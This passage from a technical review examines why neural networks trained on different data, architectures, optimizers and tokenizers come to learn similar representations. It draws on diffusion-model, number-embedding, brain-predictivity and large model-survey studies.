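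The result probably differs from ColorShapeDigit's because every city task depends on the same coordinates. In ColorShapeDigit, a network can predict a picture's colour and discard its shape, or the reverse, if the two vary independently. Representing the coordinates is useful for any pair of city tasks, and one task apparently leaves more freedom in how to arrange them than two do. Whether task diversity has the same effect in language models depends on how far their many tasks share hidden variables. Park also tested only one architecture, so the result doesn't show that diversity makes different architectures converge.

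### Disjoint samples of one distribution

Diffusion models provide a more visual test of whether networks must train on the same examples to learn similar things. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a picture by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. If the procedure adds no randomness, each model's picture depends only on the starting noise, so researchers can give two models the same noise and compare the pictures.

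*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes two networks trained on separate sets of 20,000 bedroom photographs. The networks generated nearly identical bedrooms from the same noise. The two pictures resembled each other more than either resembled the closest photograph in its model's training set, so the networks were not simply reproducing memorized images.

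Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, repeated the test with two sets of 30,000 faces and added a second architecture. Convolutional networks and transformers produced similar faces from the same noise, whichever half of the data they had seen. Much of this agreement follows from very simple statistics. Along a principal component of the images with variance λ, the best linear noise remover keeps a fraction

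λ / (λ + σ²)

of each noisy image's deviation from the average, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Two random halves of a large collection have almost the same averages and variances. If λ is 4.0 in one half and 4.1 in the other, and σ² is 1, the fractions are 0.800 and 0.804. The two linear models then treat every image almost identically, although they have no training image in common.

To test this explanation, the researchers split the data so that the halves differed in mean or variance along a chosen component. If λ is 4 in one half and 1 in the other, the fractions become 0.8 and 0.5. Deep networks trained on mismatched halves produced much less consistent pictures. The halves share no images whether they are matched or mismatched, and only the match between their distributions changes, so this is one of the clearest separations of the effect of specific examples from the effect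 of their distribution. The linear account is incomplete, however. Faces closer to its prediction were more consistent across halves, but the correlation was only 0.24.

Networks trained on more data agree on finer details. In the linear theory, a limited sample acts like extra noise and makes the model flatten directions with little variance, which hold the details of an image. This effect is strongest when the actual noise is low. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) found a matching pattern in networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 celebrity photographs. The networks agreed on the overall structure of faces but diverged when removing small amounts of noise. Networks trained on between 1 and 10,000 images diverged substantially more at every noise level.

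These experiments compared outputs, not representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves, for a family of models that includes next-token language models, that two models can assign nearly the same probabilities to the data and still have dissimilar representations. This also happened in experiments on CIFAR-10. The diffusion results therefore show that networks trained on separate samples can learn nearly the same function, but not that their representations are similar. The ResNet pairs trained on no common images are better evidence about hidden layers, and those agreed only moderately.

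Changing only how features correlate in the training data can alter what a network represents. Hermann and Lampinen generated pictures in which colour and shape matched perfectly, so that either one was enough to predict the label. After AlexNet was trained on these pictures, colour remained almost perfectly decodable, but shape was harder to decode from some layers than it had been before training. Only quite strong correlations had much effect. Two photo collections with the same kinds of object could therefore produce different representations if colour reliably predicts the label in only one of them.

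### Everyday, satellite and microscope images

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) changed the data distribution much more in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, varying model size, training length and image type. Three of the models had 300 million parameters each and differed only in whether their 10 million training images were everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells.

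The researchers measured how similar each model was to the human brain, not to the other models. Eight people had looked at photographs during brain scans, and four others had done so during magnetic recordings of brain activity. For each model, the researchers fitted a linear map from its activations to the brain responses. Their encoding score is the correlation between the map's predictions and the brain responses to new images. Two other scores measured whether the model's early and late layers corresponded to early and late stages of processing in the brain.

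All three factors mattered:

- **Training length:** the largest model's encoding score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards, averaged over the brain. In the best-predicted location it reached 0.45.
- **Size:** with 1.7 billion training images, the score rose from 0.096 for a model with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion.
- **Image type:** training on any of the three types raised all the scores, but everyday photographs led to higher ones than satellite or cell images, including in the first visual area of the cortex.

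A model can see the same images repeatedly, so longer training does not necessarily mean more distinct data. The study includes 300-million-parameter models trained on 10 million and on 1.7 billion everyday photographs, but their batch sizes also differed, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the amount of data.

The lower scores for satellite and cell images show that image type changes what a model represents. If the three models' representations differed only by an invertible linear map, they should predict brain activity about equally well. The study trained only one model per image type, so it can't show how much of the difference would remain with other random initializations. The test images were also everyday scenes, and only one of the three models was trained on such images.

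Equal brain scores would be much weaker evidence that two models have similar representations. Suppose two models' predictions each correlate at 0.45 with the responses at one location. The two predictions could then correlate with each other at anywhere from about −0.6 to 1, because each model may capture a different part of the response. So larger DINOv3 models could become more brain-like without becoming more like each other. To find out whether they converge, Raugel and colleagues would need to compare the models directly, for example with mKNN on all three types of image.

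### Shared training corpora

Public language models may have similar representations only because their developers use much of the same text. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that models of the size it studies cannot have fully independent training data. Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo draw on overlapping collections that include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub, books and Wikipedia.

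The paper gives three reasons why overlap in training data may not explain the similarity it found. First, vision and language models also share structure, although one kind learns from images and the other from text. This rules out identical training examples as the cause, but photographs and text from the web describe many of the same things, so their distributions are related. Second, the similarity persists between MAE, trained on ImageNet, and CLIP, trained on captioned web images. This shows that similarity can survive a large change in data, but not how much higher it would be with the same data. Third, untrained networks had almost no similarity. This is evidence against architecture as the whole cause, but it has no bearing on overlap because untrained networks have seen no data.

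The controlled experiments support a weaker version of the shared-corpus explanation. Overlap raises similarity, but models with no training examples in common can already be fairly similar if their data come from the same distribution. For nanoGPT, sharing whole text collections also had a larger effect than sharing passages of Shakespeare. If training data make public language models alike, it may therefore be more because the datasets contain the same kinds of text than because they contain the same documents. A shared corpus also doesn't make every pair of models similar, as Gabriel and colleagues found for the final layers of Pythia and Mamba.

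No one appears to have tested the explanation at the scale of current language models. A direct test would need several large models with the same architecture and training budget. Some pairs would train on the same documents, some on separate documents from the same sources, and others on different kinds of text, such as fiction and scientific articles. Researchers would also have to remove near-copies, because the same news story can appear on hundreds of websites and end up in both halves of a split. They could repeat each condition with a second random initialization to measure how much of any difference comes from the data. The size of the overlap effect in large models is still unknown, and the weaker trends in language generation are a reason not to extrapolate from nanoGPT.

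## An experiment on numbers that varies data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer

Most of the training experiments so far changed one factor, so they can't show how its effect depends on the others. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied four in *Convergent Evolution*: the training text, the architecture, the tokenizer and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. To keep this manageable, they studied one concept, the whole numbers from 0 to 999, in models of about 300 million parameters. Their language models trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text and used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which gives each of these numbers its own token. Each number therefore has one embedding, the vector the model looks up before its first layer.

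### Why number embeddings are periodic

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had found that number embeddings in public models contain regular waves. To detect them, take the embeddings e(0), e(1), … e(N − 1) in order and compute the power at period T,

‖(1/√N) Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πin/T)‖².

The power at period T is large when the embeddings follow a pattern that repeats every T numbers. In GPT-2-XL, the power spiked at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

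Fu and colleagues found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers, Mamba models, LSTMs and older word vectors. The same spikes appear in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved.

The three spikes probably come from people's preference for round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) reports 14,819 uses of the number 100 in 100 million words of British English, but only 881 of 99 and 429 of 101. *On Round Numbers* (Jansen and Pollmann, 2001) also links number frequency to roundness in Dutch, German and French. A peak at every tenth number consists of a wave with period 10 and its overtones, which have periods 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. A preference for multiples of ten is therefore enough to produce all three spikes, and any model whose embeddings reflect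 how common a number is will show them too.

### Why a spike is not enough

A model can't learn that 347 and 7 have the same last digit just from how common each number is. Fu and colleagues tested whether embeddings contain this kind of information by using linear probes to predict n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from the embedding of n. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance in the same way as Geirhos and colleagues' error consistency. κ is 0 at chance and 100 percent for a perfect probe. For mod 10, where guessing is right 10 percent of the time, a κ of 85 percent means the probe is right 86.5 percent of the time.

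Two models can therefore agree by having the same spikes, which Fu and colleagues call "spectral convergence". They can also agree in a stronger sense, "geometric convergence", when a linear probe can separate the residue classes (the groups of numbers with the same remainder) in both. Neither term means that similarity rises with size or capability.

A model can have the spike without the separable classes. For example, each number n from 0 to 7 could have the one-dimensional embedding e(n) = r + Bm, where r is 0 for even n and 1 for odd n, and m is n/2 rounded down.

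| B | Even numbers | Odd numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 |
| 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 1, 11, 21, 31 |

The odd numbers average 1 more than the even ones in both rows, so the power at period 2 is the same. With B = 0.1, a cut at 0.65 separates the two classes perfectly. With B = 10, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, and the best single cut classifies only five of the eight correctly. For the numbers 0 to 999, the best cut would classify 501 of the 1,000 correctly.

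Fu and colleagues prove the general version. The total power at period T and its overtones equals N times the variance between the class averages. If this power is zero, all classes have the same average, and a logistic regression, the type of linear probe they used, can't do better than chance. (Other linear classifiers sometimes can. If one class sits at −1, −1 and 2 and the other at 1, 1 and −2, both average 0, but a cut at zero gets four of the six points right.)

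The power doesn't measure how spread out the numbers within a class are. How well the best direction separates the classes depends on the ratio of between-class variance to within-class variance. For a given power, the upper and lower limits on this ratio differ by a factor of (T − 1)c, where c is the largest within-class variance in any direction divided by the smallest.

### Architecture and optimizer

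The trained models had similar spikes but very different probe scores for mod 10:

| Model | κ with Muon | κ with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM with residual connections | – | 39 |
| LSTM | – | about 0 |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best direction separated the classes about a hundred times less well. The LSTM's c was 8,569, so its power alone determines its separability only to within a factor of about 77,000. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference.

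Adding residual (skip) connections to the LSTM lowered c to 1,048 and raised κ to 39 for mod 10 and 85 for mod 2. The improved LSTM is still recurrent, as are Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, so recurrence in general is not the obstacle. It is less clear why the improved LSTM still lags behind. The original LSTM had only 101 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with 185 to 189 million in the other models, and it had no normalization layers. These differences could matter as much as the way it carries context.

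AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon instead orthogonalizes the update to each weight matrix, which makes the update about equally large in all directions. Switching from AdamW to Muon raised the transformer's score by 13 points and Gated DeltaNet's by 8, but lowered Mamba-2's by 3. The Muon runs still used AdamW to train the embeddings, at the same learning rate as the AdamW runs, so the change of optimizer must have affected the number embeddings indirectly, through what the other layers learned.

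The reversal for Mamba-2 is small, and Fu and colleagues used the same learning rates for every architecture, so tuning might remove it. The optimizer's effect may also depend on the amount of data. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared how much models learned and forgot during fine-tuning. Models pretrained with Muon did better when pretraining data were limited, but those pretrained with AdamW did better when there were enough data. The study measured performance, not representations, but its result is a reason not to extrapolate from 10 billion tokens.

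The gaps between the successful architectures may also close with more training. κ for mod 10 was at least 99 percent in eight public models, which ranged from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) and included two Mamba models. The scores in the table could therefore partly reflect how quickly each architecture learns the classes.

A low score also doesn't always mean the information is missing. The transformer trained with Muon scored 85 for mod 10 but only 64 for mod 5, even though a number's last digit determines its remainder mod 5. One possible reason is that a mod-5 probe has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 in the same class, and the model may place them far apart because one is even and the other odd. Scores for mod 3, 7 and 9 were near chance.

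### What the model learns from the text

To find out which property of the text matters, Fu and colleagues kept the transformer architecture and the Muon optimizer fixed and changed either the training data or how much of it the model could process at once.

| Change | κ for mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
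| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context limited to two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random | about 0 |

The spikes hardly changed in any of these conditions. Replacing every number with one drawn at random from the usual frequency distribution kept the spikes but removed the separable classes. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the spikes, while the classes depend on which words and numbers occur together, which is consistent with the co-occurrence theory.

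The swapped numbers kept their natural order but no longer matched the surrounding words, so the remaining score of 28.8 must come from how numbers follow one another, for example in lists. With only one number visible at a time, the model had to rely on the surrounding words and still scored 45.0, so both sources of information contribute.

It is harder to say how much each contributes. To isolate the numbers, the researchers divided each text into segments and stopped the model from using text outside the current segment. This also shortened the context, which lowers the score by itself, so the drop from 85.4 to 45.0 can't be attributed entirely to the loss of other numbers.

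Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model and the one trained on redrawn numbers to add six- and nine-digit numbers. The original learned much faster. Separable classes may have helped, but redrawing the numbers also removed everything else the model could have learned about them from the text.

### Addition and the tokenizer

In another set of experiments, Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on addition problems alone. In nine-digit addition, the tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits. Take 251,742 + 316,689 = 568,431. To produce the last token, the model has to add 742 and 689, which gives 1,431, and keep only 431. Each output token follows the rule

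c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

so the model has to learn addition modulo 1000 although nobody set it that task explicitly. Because 1000 = 2³ × 5³, patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 are useful for this. The models also used the same vectors to read and to output numbers, so training on the answers directly shaped the embeddings. With both Muon and AdamW, the models developed the same spikes and had nearly perfect probe scores for mod 2, 5 and 10.

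In three-digit addition, every number and every sum was a single token. No sum exceeded 999, so the data fit addition modulo 1111 as well as addition modulo 1000. The spectra now differed between optimizers and random seeds, and probe scores stayed near chance. Of the two AdamW runs, one suddenly learned to solve new problems late in training, and the other never did.

The nine-digit task is also harder and offers far more distinct examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizer. A better test compared two tokenizers on six-digit addition. Only the models that split numbers into groups of three digits developed the spikes and separable classes. But a tokenizer that gives each six-digit number its own token needs up to a million tokens, so each embedding gets much less training, which may explain part of the difference.

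The base in which numbers are written also matters. Training on six-digit addition in base 10 made the classes for mod 2, 5 and 10 separable, and training in base 15 did the same for mod 3, 5 and 15. Base 16 produced no separable classes. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15, unlike 16, are products of two numbers with no common factor, which lets a model split the problem into independent parts. This explanation is incomplete, because a model working in base 16 could still calculate whether each digit of the sum is odd or even separately from the rest.

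A model can learn single-token addition without learning periodic embeddings, but having them helps. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small from scratch on these addition problems, it got 54 percent of the test problems right. With frozen embeddings from a model pretrained on text, it got 100 percent right with all five random seeds.

### Other layers and other concepts

Fu and colleagues tested each model separately, without computing a similarity score between models. Two models can have the same κ and still arrange the ten classes differently. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of eight public models directly, using representational similarity analysis. For every pair of models, the number embeddings were more similar than those of 1,000 randomly chosen tokens. This supports the claim that models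 represent numbers alike, but it also means that the similarity of number embeddings is a poor guide to similarity across the rest of the vocabulary. There are exceptions even for numbers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found little of the usual wave pattern in OLMo 2 32B.

The controlled experiments also cover only embeddings. Fu and colleagues probed the middle layers of seven public models on numbers of up to six digits, and κ for mod 10 was at least 98 percent. The middle layers therefore contain this information too, but the models differ in too many ways to show how architecture or optimizer affects their hidden layers.

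The distinction between a visible pattern and usable structure probably applies to other concepts too. Language models arrange the months in a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle. When they copied part of the model's internal state from the problem "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. It used the same 28 neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

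Llama-3.1-8B's representations of weekdays also form a circle, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the model uses them more like seven separate points. Moving a representation from one day towards the next at an early layer had little effect at first, then abruptly changed the model's output. Neither times of day nor uncertainty between two days filled the gaps between the points. Two models that both arrange weekdays or months in a circle show evidence of similar geometry, but they may use it differently.

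## Surveys of many public models

Surveys of public models can include far larger models than those in the number experiments because other people have already paid for the training. Researchers download dozens or hundreds of trained models, run the same images or texts through all of them, and compute a score for each model or pair of models. They then group the models by objective, architecture, data or size and check which grouping best accounts for the scores.

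The weakness of this design is that the factors are correlated. In the survey of 64 vision models by Ciernik and colleagues, the overlap between objective and data noted earlier extends to architecture, since 12 of the 14 image-text models were transformers. Adding more models with the same combinations of factors wouldn't separate their effects.

A model's category can also leave out part of its training. The survey counts four versions of BEiT as supervised because they were trained on labels, although BEiT's training starts with masked reconstruction.

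To reduce confounding, researchers compare only models that differ in a single factor, such as ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks. This matching can shrink a survey of 162 models to groups of nine or ten.

### Consistency across datasets

Ciernik and colleagues computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models on each of 23 image collections, using at most 10,000 images from each. They measured consistency, meaning whether the pairs that are most similar on one collection are also the most similar on another, by correlating the two collections' CKA scores.

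Consistency measures whether pairs of models keep the same relative similarity across datasets, not how similar the models are. If three pairs score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on flowers and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on satellite images, the consistency is a perfect 1, although every score has changed by 0.4. If three other pairs score 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 on flowers and 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 on satellite images, the consistency is −1, although the models in each pair are very similar on both datasets.

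The average correlation over all pairs of collections was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The ranking of model pairs by similarity is therefore largely the same across collections, even though the scores differ.

Grouping by objective produced the largest differences. Self-supervised models were the most consistent, and comparisons between image-text and supervised models were the least consistent. Convolutional networks and transformers were about equally consistent, and comparisons between the two designs were slightly less so. Models in the same size category were somewhat more consistent than models in different categories.

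As a check, Ciernik and colleagues chose six models, one for each combination of the three kinds of objective and two architectures, ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer. They compared each one with the three groups of models. The pattern by objective was the same for both architectures, which is good evidence that architecture and size don't explain it. But the six included image-text models that learned from web captions, so the check doesn't separate the effect of objective from the effect of data.

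Self-supervised models might also look more consistent because their similarity scores are more widely spread, which makes a correlation easier to preserve. The self-supervised group included networks trained to solve jigsaw puzzles, detect rotations, reconstruct hidden patches and match altered copies of an image, so some pairs were probably far more alike than others. Image-text models were all highly similar to one another, which leaves less spread. Ciernik and colleagues mention the variety of self-supervised tasks as a possible explanation, but they favour another, that training on labels or captions ties a representation to particular categories. The six-model check also fits the statistical explanation, because even the supervised and image-text models were more consistent with the self-supervised group than with their own.

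The survey's cleanest test of data used four convolutional architectures, each with one version trained on ImageNet-1k and another on Places365, so both groups had the same architectures and objective. The Places365 models were more consistent. The researchers suggest that a narrower subject leaves fewer possible solutions, while ImageNet's variety lets networks rely on different shortcuts. Each correlation was calculated from only six points, one for each pair of models in a group. Still, this test found a noticeable effect of data, whereas the survey's main comparison, which grouped models mostly by the size of their training data, found little.

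### Dependence on comparison inputs

The same models can look similar on one set of images and dissimilar on another. One cluster of mostly supervised models had high CKA on photographs of pets and low CKA on ImageNet-1k. Image-text models were most alike on everyday photographs, while a cluster of self-supervised models was most alike on satellite images and tissue scans. Similarity varied most across image sets for pairs of models whose average similarity was moderate.

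Rankings of model pairs agreed more between image collections of the same type than between collections of different types. The rankings from eye scans, tissue scans and photographs of aircraft agreed poorly with those from almost every other collection. A survey that uses only ImageNet could therefore rank model pairs incorrectly for medical images.

Which groups of models seem far apart also depends on the images used to compare them. Image-text and supervised models agreed less consistently on natural images than on specialized ones. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model rely on more general features when the images are unlike their training data. The link between similarity and accuracy also varies between image collections, which matters for the later question of whether capable models converge.

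### Recurring dimensions in 162 models

A CKA score doesn't reveal what two models have in common. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, therefore split each model's representation into parts and counted how widely each part recurs. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and took the activations from the layer before the output. The method has four steps:

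1. For each model, build a table S of similarities between every pair of images. The similarity is exp(−distance²/2σ²), so identical representations score 1 and distant ones approach 0.
2. Approximate S by WWᵀ, where W has one row per image, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a "dimension" that gives every image a weight. One dimension might have high weights for animals, and another for red objects.
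3. Pair the 50 dimensions of one model with the 50 of another, one to one, so that the total agreement is as high as possible. The agreement between two dimensions is the squared cosine between their columns.
4. Average each dimension's agreement over the other 161 models, and calibrate the result against shuffled images so that 0 means chance.

This gives each of 8,100 dimensions a universality score, ranging from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the method on a single model agreed at about 0.84, well above the highest score, so even the most widespread dimensions are only partly shared.

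People who looked at the top images for a sample of 1,059 dimensions could usually interpret the more universal ones. They found no clear theme in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4 percent of the most universal. Most of the universal dimensions reflected the kind of object shown. However, a dimension's universality had almost no relation to how much of its model's similarity table it accounted for, so the model-specific dimensions are not negligible.

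To test what makes some models more universal than others, Mahner and colleagues averaged the scores within each model and compared matched groups:

| Factor varied | Models | Effect size | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, all trained on ImageNet-1k labels | 64 | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Task, all ResNet-50s trained on Taskonomy images | 23 | ω² = 0.60 | < 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised objective, all ResNet-50s | 10 | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
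| SimCLR, CLIP or both combined (SLIP), all vision transformers | 9 | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, matched by architecture | 12 | g = −0.18 | > 0.99 |

ω² estimates the share of the variation between models that the factor explains, and g is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. Taskonomy is a collection of indoor photographs with targets for many visual tasks, from removing noise to naming objects.

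Universality also did not correlate reliably with a model's size or ImageNet accuracy. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality and that it is a general property of learned visual representations.

### Does any factor explain recurrence?

The conclusion is reasonable if it means that no particular design is necessary, since widely shared dimensions appear in both convolutional networks and transformers, trained with or without labels. But the factors could still affect how universal a model is.

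The Taskonomy result is strong evidence that the training task affects how universal a model's representations are. With architecture and images fixed, the type of task explained about 60 percent of the variation in universality. Models trained to classify objects or scenes were the most universal, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks were the least. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring tasks was 0.125, which is large compared with the median of 0.22 across all 162 models.

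The other tests of the objective were too small to rule out an effect. Mahner and colleagues corrected for running five tests, in effect multiplying each p-value by five. The SLIP comparison had only nine models in three groups, so ω² would have had to reach about 0.69 to be significant after that correction. It could therefore have missed an effect as large as Taskonomy's. Its estimate of 0.38 is far from zero but very uncertain. The contrastive models were nearly two standard deviations more universal than the other self-supervised ones, with a p-value of about 0.013 before the correction.

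The evidence that data don't matter is also limited, because ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k are both large, varied collections of labelled photographs. Narrower data gave lower scores. Even the most universal group of Taskonomy tasks averaged 0.12, which the researchers attribute to narrow training. In a separate set of four models that differed only in their data, the one trained on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

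Another data test compared seven CLIP models that had the same architecture and objective but were trained on different web collections. Their scores varied less than those of groups of seven models drawn at random from the full set (p = 0.009), which suggests that the choice of web collection matters little. The random groups also differed in architecture, objective and kind of data, so the result also suggests that at least one of those factors matters.

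Finally, universality depends on which models are in the survey. At least 64 of the 162 learned from ImageNet-1k labels, which raises the universality scores of dimensions common among such classifiers. The ranking of models hardly changed when the researchers drew random subsets of 32 models (correlation 0.97), but random subsets tend to keep the same mix of training tasks. A survey with equal numbers of classification, reconstruction and depth-estimation models might produce a different ranking.

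### Brain predictivity

Almost all of these 162 models came from an earlier survey, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024), which measured how well 224 vision models predict activity in the human visual system. The images used for training had the largest and most consistent effect on prediction. Convolutional networks and transformers did about equally well when other factors were held constant, as did purely visual contrastive models and models trained with language.

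Other work supports the view that training data matters. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021) reports that networks trained on the broad ImageNet or Places datasets predicted brain responses better than networks of the same architecture trained on faces. Raugel and colleagues also found an effect of image type when they trained the models themselves.

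The objective can still matter if the tasks differ enough. An earlier survey of 72 models, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (2021), found clear differences between models trained on different tasks, with classification and self-supervised models ahead. The 2024 comparison of contrastive models with and without language covers a much narrower range of objectives.

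Architecture may matter more in surveys of small models. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf compared over 600 models with eight sets of brain recordings. According to the EPFL page on the project, architectures differed sharply when training data and compute were small, but less as both increased.

How well models predict the brain is a poor substitute for comparing their representations directly. Conwell and colleagues found that many models predict the brain about equally well despite clear differences in their representations, and they suspect that the usual methods of fitting models to brain data are too flexible. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang, 2024) reports that networks with the same architecture but different objectives and training data arrange their intermediate layers very differently, even when their brain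 scores are similar.

One reason may be that the comparison depends on a small shared part of each representation. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. Mahner and colleagues also found that more universal models better predicted activity in macaque visual cortex (a correlation of 0.74). Two models could therefore share the part that predicts the brain and differ in much of the rest.

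### Overlap in errors

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared the mistakes of 82 image classifiers. They paired each model with the same base model, a ResNet-50, and counted the ImageNet test images that only one of the pair classified correctly. In the main analysis, they used only models with 74 to 78 percent accuracy, so that differences in accuracy would not dominate the results.

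| Main difference from the base model | Images only one model got right |
|---|---|
| Random start | 8.5% |
| Training settings, such as learning rate | 8.5–11.3% |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% |
| Objective or training method | 12.5–12.8% |
| Training data | 12.5–23.0% |

They conclude that errors overlap less as training methods diverge. The trend is clear from top to bottom, but it doesn't rank the factors, because the categories are cumulative. A new objective often comes with new settings, and a new dataset with a new objective and architecture. The ranges also overlap. For example, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels disagreed with the base model more often (14.7 percent) than SimCLR did (12.8 percent).

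The largest disagreements came from CLIP and ALIGN, which learned from images and text. Their developers changed the data and the objective together. These models can classify images without training on ImageNet labels, by choosing the class name that best matches the picture. ALIGN disagreed with the base model on 23.0 percent of images when used this way, but on 16.8 percent with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels. The classifier made ALIGN more accurate, which explains part of the drop. Error consistency, which corrects for accuracy, still rose from about 0.37 to 0.47, so some of the original disagreement came from how ALIGN turned its representation into an answer.

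The researchers found more direct evidence of internal differences by combining representations. They pooled the activations of the base model and a second model, then selected the least redundant ones. They needed 2,304 activations on average to reach 76 percent accuracy when the second model differed only in its random initialization, 1,392 when it had a different architecture, and 512 when it was trained on different data. Differently trained networks evidently contain complementary information. CKA and error consistency were not well correlated in the six comparisons the researchers plotted, so overlap in errors can't be used to estimate CKA.

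### Four language models

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports a larger role for architecture. The study compared three models in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) with the encoder of FLAN-T5-base, in which tokens attend in both directions. Each of the four models came from a different organisation.

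Middle-layer CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 among the first three models, but only 0.01 to 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. The mKNN comparison was inconclusive because the ranges overlapped (0.19 to 0.43 among the first three models and 0.10 to 0.40 with FLAN-T5). A further test used small networks trained to translate one model's activations into another's. For translations among the first three models, a question's translated activations matched the correct one of 20 stored representations 45 to 50 percent of the time. For translations from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the rate was 5 percent, which is chance.

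The CKA result is fragile. Untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 had a CKA of about 0.81, while the trained versions, which were expected to be more similar, had 0.01. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this reversal to a few very large activations in the trained models. The small comparison set, with 24 pairs of concepts, probably also contributed, since unrelated layers with 800 evenly varying neurons would score about 0.94 on 48 inputs. mKNN scored the trained pair higher, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained pair.

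Even with a better measure, comparing these four models can't establish an effect of architecture, because FLAN-T5 is the only one with two-way attention. It also had a different pretraining objective, and the effect of that, or of anything else unusual about the model, would look like an effect of architecture.

### Why surveys name different factors

Part of the disagreement comes from what each survey measures. Ciernik and colleagues measured whether the order of similarity scores is stable, Mahner and colleagues measured how often dimensions recur, Conwell and colleagues measured how well models predict the brain, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured which images models get wrong. A factor can affect one of these and barely change another. For example, Ciernik and colleagues found that image-text models were the most similar group but not the most consistent. Mahner and colleagues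 used mostly the same models as Conwell and colleagues but reached a different conclusion about data, based on recurring dimensions rather than brain prediction.

The range of models matters just as much, because a factor explains more of the variation when the models differ more in that factor. Suppose the objective contributes a variance of 1 in a set that includes both denoising and classification, but only 0.1 in a set of similar contrastive methods. If everything else contributes 0.5 in both sets, the objective explains 67 percent of the variation in the first and 17 percent in the second. The Taskonomy comparison covers very different tasks, while the ImageNet comparison covers two related datasets, so their effect sizes don't show that objective matters more than data in general.

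A larger survey would help separate the effects of objective and data only if it included the missing combinations, such as image-text models trained on ImageNet-sized collections and supervised models trained on billions of web images. The SLIP models are a start, since they share a training collection and differ in their objective. Comparing a few dozen more models like these, on several image collections and with the same measures, would distinguish the two effects better than adding several hundred more of the public models already available.

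## Checkpoint studies of when layers settle and models become alike

Researchers use checkpoints saved during training to study when a layer settles and when two models become similar. They compare a layer with its own final state to find when it settles, and compare two models with each other, usually at the same step, to find when they become similar. Surveys can't show when models became similar because they compare them after training has finished.

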